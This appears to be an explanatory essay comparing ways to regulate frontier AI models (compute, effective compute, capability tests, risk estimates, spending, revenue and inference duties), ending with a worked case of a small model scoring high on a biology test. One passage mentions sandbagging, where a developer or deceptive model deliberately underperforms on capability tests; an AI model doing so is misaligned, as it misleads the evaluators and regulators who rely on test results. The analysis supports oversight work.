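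The best reply is that a filter also decides which models nobody examines. The share of dangerous models that such a system catches is

share caught = share above the threshold × share that the tests recognise.

If 80% of dangerous models exceed the threshold and the tests detect 90% of those, the system catches 72% of all dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this only to 80%. Nobody knows the real percentages, so a regulator can't yet tell whether it would gain more from better tests or from a lower threshold.

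Some of the 2024 advice is also out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was about 14%. The reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero later took about a fifth of the base model's compute. Heim and Koessler also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Reasoning training has since produced large gains on mathematics and science tests, which makes that less certain. Counting only pre-training would now leave out a larger share of the total compute, including some of the most productive compute.

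Supporters of prohibition object instead that a filter allows the training run to go ahead. Heim and Koessler have a partial answer. Developers know the planned compute in advance, so a regulator can require strong security before training starts, which makes the finished model harder to steal. If tests later show that the model is harmless, the developer can relax the precautions. But security doesn't help if the developer itself wants to use a dangerous model, or if a rival government doesn't trust the developer not to.

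Even when a compute threshold is used only as a filter, it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it over time. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, so that it still catches models with the same capabilities. But those methods also let universities and small companies build such models, and a lower threshold would burden many of them. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold either way, including how well society learns to defend itself, and leave the decision to regulators.

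### The case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. She doubts that training compute is a good enough proxy for risk and argues that fixed thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Citing her, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that nobody understands well how compute used for post-training or inference changes a model's performance, and that the rules for counting FLOP remain ambiguous.

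Evidence since 2024 has strengthened this case. Developers working at the same time differ widely in how much capability they get from their compute, and small reasoning models have outperformed much larger ones. Meanwhile, the European threshold has not changed.

A poor threshold can also do harm if people trust it. A regulator with a small staff may spend its time on paperwork for large, harmless models while a more dangerous one falls below the threshold. Customers may assume that a model exempt from the heavier rules is safe. That mistake could be worse than having no threshold, because without one people would at least know that the model had not been checked.

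Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. Under the European law, developers can contest the result of crossing a threshold, and the American order mainly required developers to report. A compute threshold can be useful for deciding which developers to question even if it is too crude to settle whether a model is dangerous.

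This answer works better for triggers than for caps. A developer above a trigger can show that its model is harmless, but a model above a cap is never built, so nobody finds out whether prohibiting it was a mistake. The institute accepts all the weaknesses it takes from Hooker and still prefers a compute cap, because compute is one of the few things an inspector can measure before training. To defeat that argument, a critic needs an alternative that is also available before training.

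### Effective compute and tests of capability

The same four questions apply to each alternative: how close the measure is to the harm, when its result is known, whether an outsider can check it, and how quickly it goes out of date.

Effective compute seems the most natural correction, since it accounts for better methods as well as the amount of arithmetic used in training. To calculate it, someone chooses an older reference model and a measure of performance, then estimates how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the new model's performance. Heim and Koessler observe that the result is only as good as the chosen measure. If the measure is prediction error, effective compute is little better than raw compute as an indicator of danger. If it is a test of capability, a developer can manipulate the effective compute figure by manipulating the test.

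Effective compute also depends heavily on how fast methods have improved. Suppose a regulator has no direct comparison and adjusts a 5 × 10^24 FLOP model for two years of average progress. The model's effective compute is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP if methods improve threefold a year, and 5 × 10^26 if they improve tenfold. Whether it crosses a legal threshold of 10^26 would therefore depend on which estimate of progress the regulator believed. An outsider would need details of the developer's methods to make a better estimate, and the company has good reason to keep those details secret. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation, but think companies can use it internally to decide when to pause and run safety tests.

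Tests of dangerous capability measure something much closer to the harm than training compute does, such as whether a model helps a novice grow a virus or can break into a computer by itself. The results stay relevant when training methods improve, but the tests need updating because attackers find better ways to use a model and easy questions become uninformative as developers improve their models.

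Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing it may only show that the testers used the wrong instructions, since small changes in wording can alter the result considerably. Companies can also choose favourable tests, and a developer, or even a deceptive model, might deliberately produce a poor result, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2026, Barnett still considered the work of connecting test results to realistic threats to be at an early stage.

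Risk estimates are closer still, since they are meant to give the likelihood of a given harm. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues would like similar figures for AI, so that a regulator could measure the risks of a cyberattack and an epidemic on the same scale. They don't think anyone can estimate AI risks reliably enough to base decisions on such figures alone. For now, they would use the figures to choose capability thresholds. An expert would trace how a capability could lead to harm, estimate how likely each step is, and set the threshold where the total risk became unacceptable.

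Even when the estimates are rough, this method makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it has built is acceptable, because the company has fixed an acceptable level of risk in advance. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

### Money

A cost threshold is easy to explain and spares small developers. California's SB 1047 began in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed added a condition for coverage, that the training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

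A fixed spending limit loosens faster than a fixed compute limit if compute keeps getting cheaper. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. They cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, $100 million would buy about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP after a little over four years. If methods also improved threefold a year, the capability allowed under a compute limit, measured in effective compute, would grow threefold a year, while the capability allowed under a spending limit would grow about 4.2-fold.

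A developer's accounts show its total spending, but the cost of a single model is less clear. A company that owns its chips has to decide how much of the chips' price to assign to each training run, and it has an incentive to choose a low figure. A regulator could avoid this by setting a standard price per chip-hour, but it would then be measuring little more than compute.

Revenue is even less informative about a particular model. Illinois's SB 315 sets a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Such a threshold identifies companies that can afford lawyers, testers and security staff. Auditors already know how to check revenue, and it is known before a company trains its next model. On its own, though, a revenue threshold treats a rich company's harmless model more strictly than a dangerous one from a start-up that relies on investors' money. A government laboratory may have no revenue at all.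 Revenue is therefore more useful for deciding who can bear a duty than which models need one.

### Duties on use

Regulators can also set requirements for inference, when most harm from misuse would occur. A company that hosts a model can screen requests for signs of weapons work or hacking, and Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already do some of this. It is unclear how much this screening misses. Governments could also require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as Heim has proposed elsewhere, or to report unusually large amounts of inference.

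Such duties respond to what people do, and they can account for a large inference budget, which a count of training compute leaves out. But the information arrives late, sometimes during the attack. Screening also requires somebody to read or analyse private requests. Inspectors would find it much harder to show that an existing model is not doing forbidden work than to show that nobody is training a new one. Barnett suggests verifying that chips run only approved models, which would avoid judging each request, but this requires monitoring equipment that isn't yet robust against a determined government.

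None of these duties applies to someone who downloads a model and runs it on a few chips at home or in an office. The table compares how the measures would work for a model whose developer keeps control of it.

| Measure | Closeness to harm | When known | Can an outsider check it? | What makes it go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distant | Estimated before training | Yes, through chip and cloud records | Better methods, more inference |
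| Effective compute | Depends on the chosen test | After training | Only with access to secret methods | Slower in principle, but needs new comparisons |
| Tests of dangerous capability | Close | During and after training | With access and expert staff | New ways of using the model, outgrown tests |
| Estimates of risk | Closest | Usually after capability tests | Hard, because much is judgement | Changes in attackers and defences |
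| Spending on training | Distant | Budgeted before training | Mostly, through accounts | Cheaper chips and better methods |
| Developer's revenue | Very distant | Before training | Yes, through audited accounts | Inflation, new kinds of developer |
| Duties on inference | Close to misuse | During use | On hosted services, not on private chips | Smaller models, cheaper inference |

The measures available early are less direct indicators of harm than those available later, so Heim and Koessler suggest combining them. Compute combined with capability tests would identify the most capable models, while compute combined with the number of users would identify those whose failures could affect the most people. EU law already lets the European Commission consider a model's reach, and presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. A combination still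 needs a way to identify dangerous models that are small, cheap and little used.

### A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer has just trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to publish the weights next week. The model scores very well on a multiple-choice biology test that includes questions about dangerous viruses. Its training compute is close to that of gpt-oss-120b, which stayed below OpenAI's High level.

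Under the draft treaty, the biology score would make no difference, because the developer broke the rules by training with five times the permitted compute, even if the model is harmless. An exemption for medical technology might have allowed the run under supervision, but only if officials had agreed beforehand. If the developer had finished the model before the treaty began, people could keep using it and could train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the compute originally used. Officials might respond to the score by lowering the cap for new models, but they would not withdraw this one. Barnett would also ask whether someone could modify it to help make a weapon, because then governments would have to control its use.

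The model falls below a trigger at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. European officials could still apply the heavier duties on other grounds, but they would first have to learn of the biology result, which came from a test the developer chose to run. Without that test, a system that filtered by compute alone would have let the model through unnoticed. Hooker's criticism fits this case well, because the low FLOP count provides no reassurance and the biology result is the only evidence of how dangerous the model is.

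The other measures give conflicting results. Adjusted for two years of progress, the model's effective compute would exceed the European threshold at either of the rates used above, but 10^26 only at the faster one. At the 2024 price, the training cost about $3.5 million, far below the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. A rule based on revenue would cover the model if a large company had trained it, but not an identical one from a small company. Duties on inference would allow a hosting company to screen biology questions, but they would lose most of their effect once the developer published the weights.

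Under Koessler and colleagues' approach, the most useful next step is to find out what the score means. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge, so the developer should check whether the model helps people with little training to plan and correct laboratory work. It should repeat the tests after removing the model's tendency to refuse, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove it too. It should also compare the model's help with what people can already get from other free models.

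The developer should wait for those results before publishing the model. The developer loses some time and its users lose some benefit, but the delay can end as soon as the tests find no substantial help to novices. If the tests do find such help, the developer could still offer the model through a service that screens requests. If the results are unclear, the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the developer should not set that level alone.
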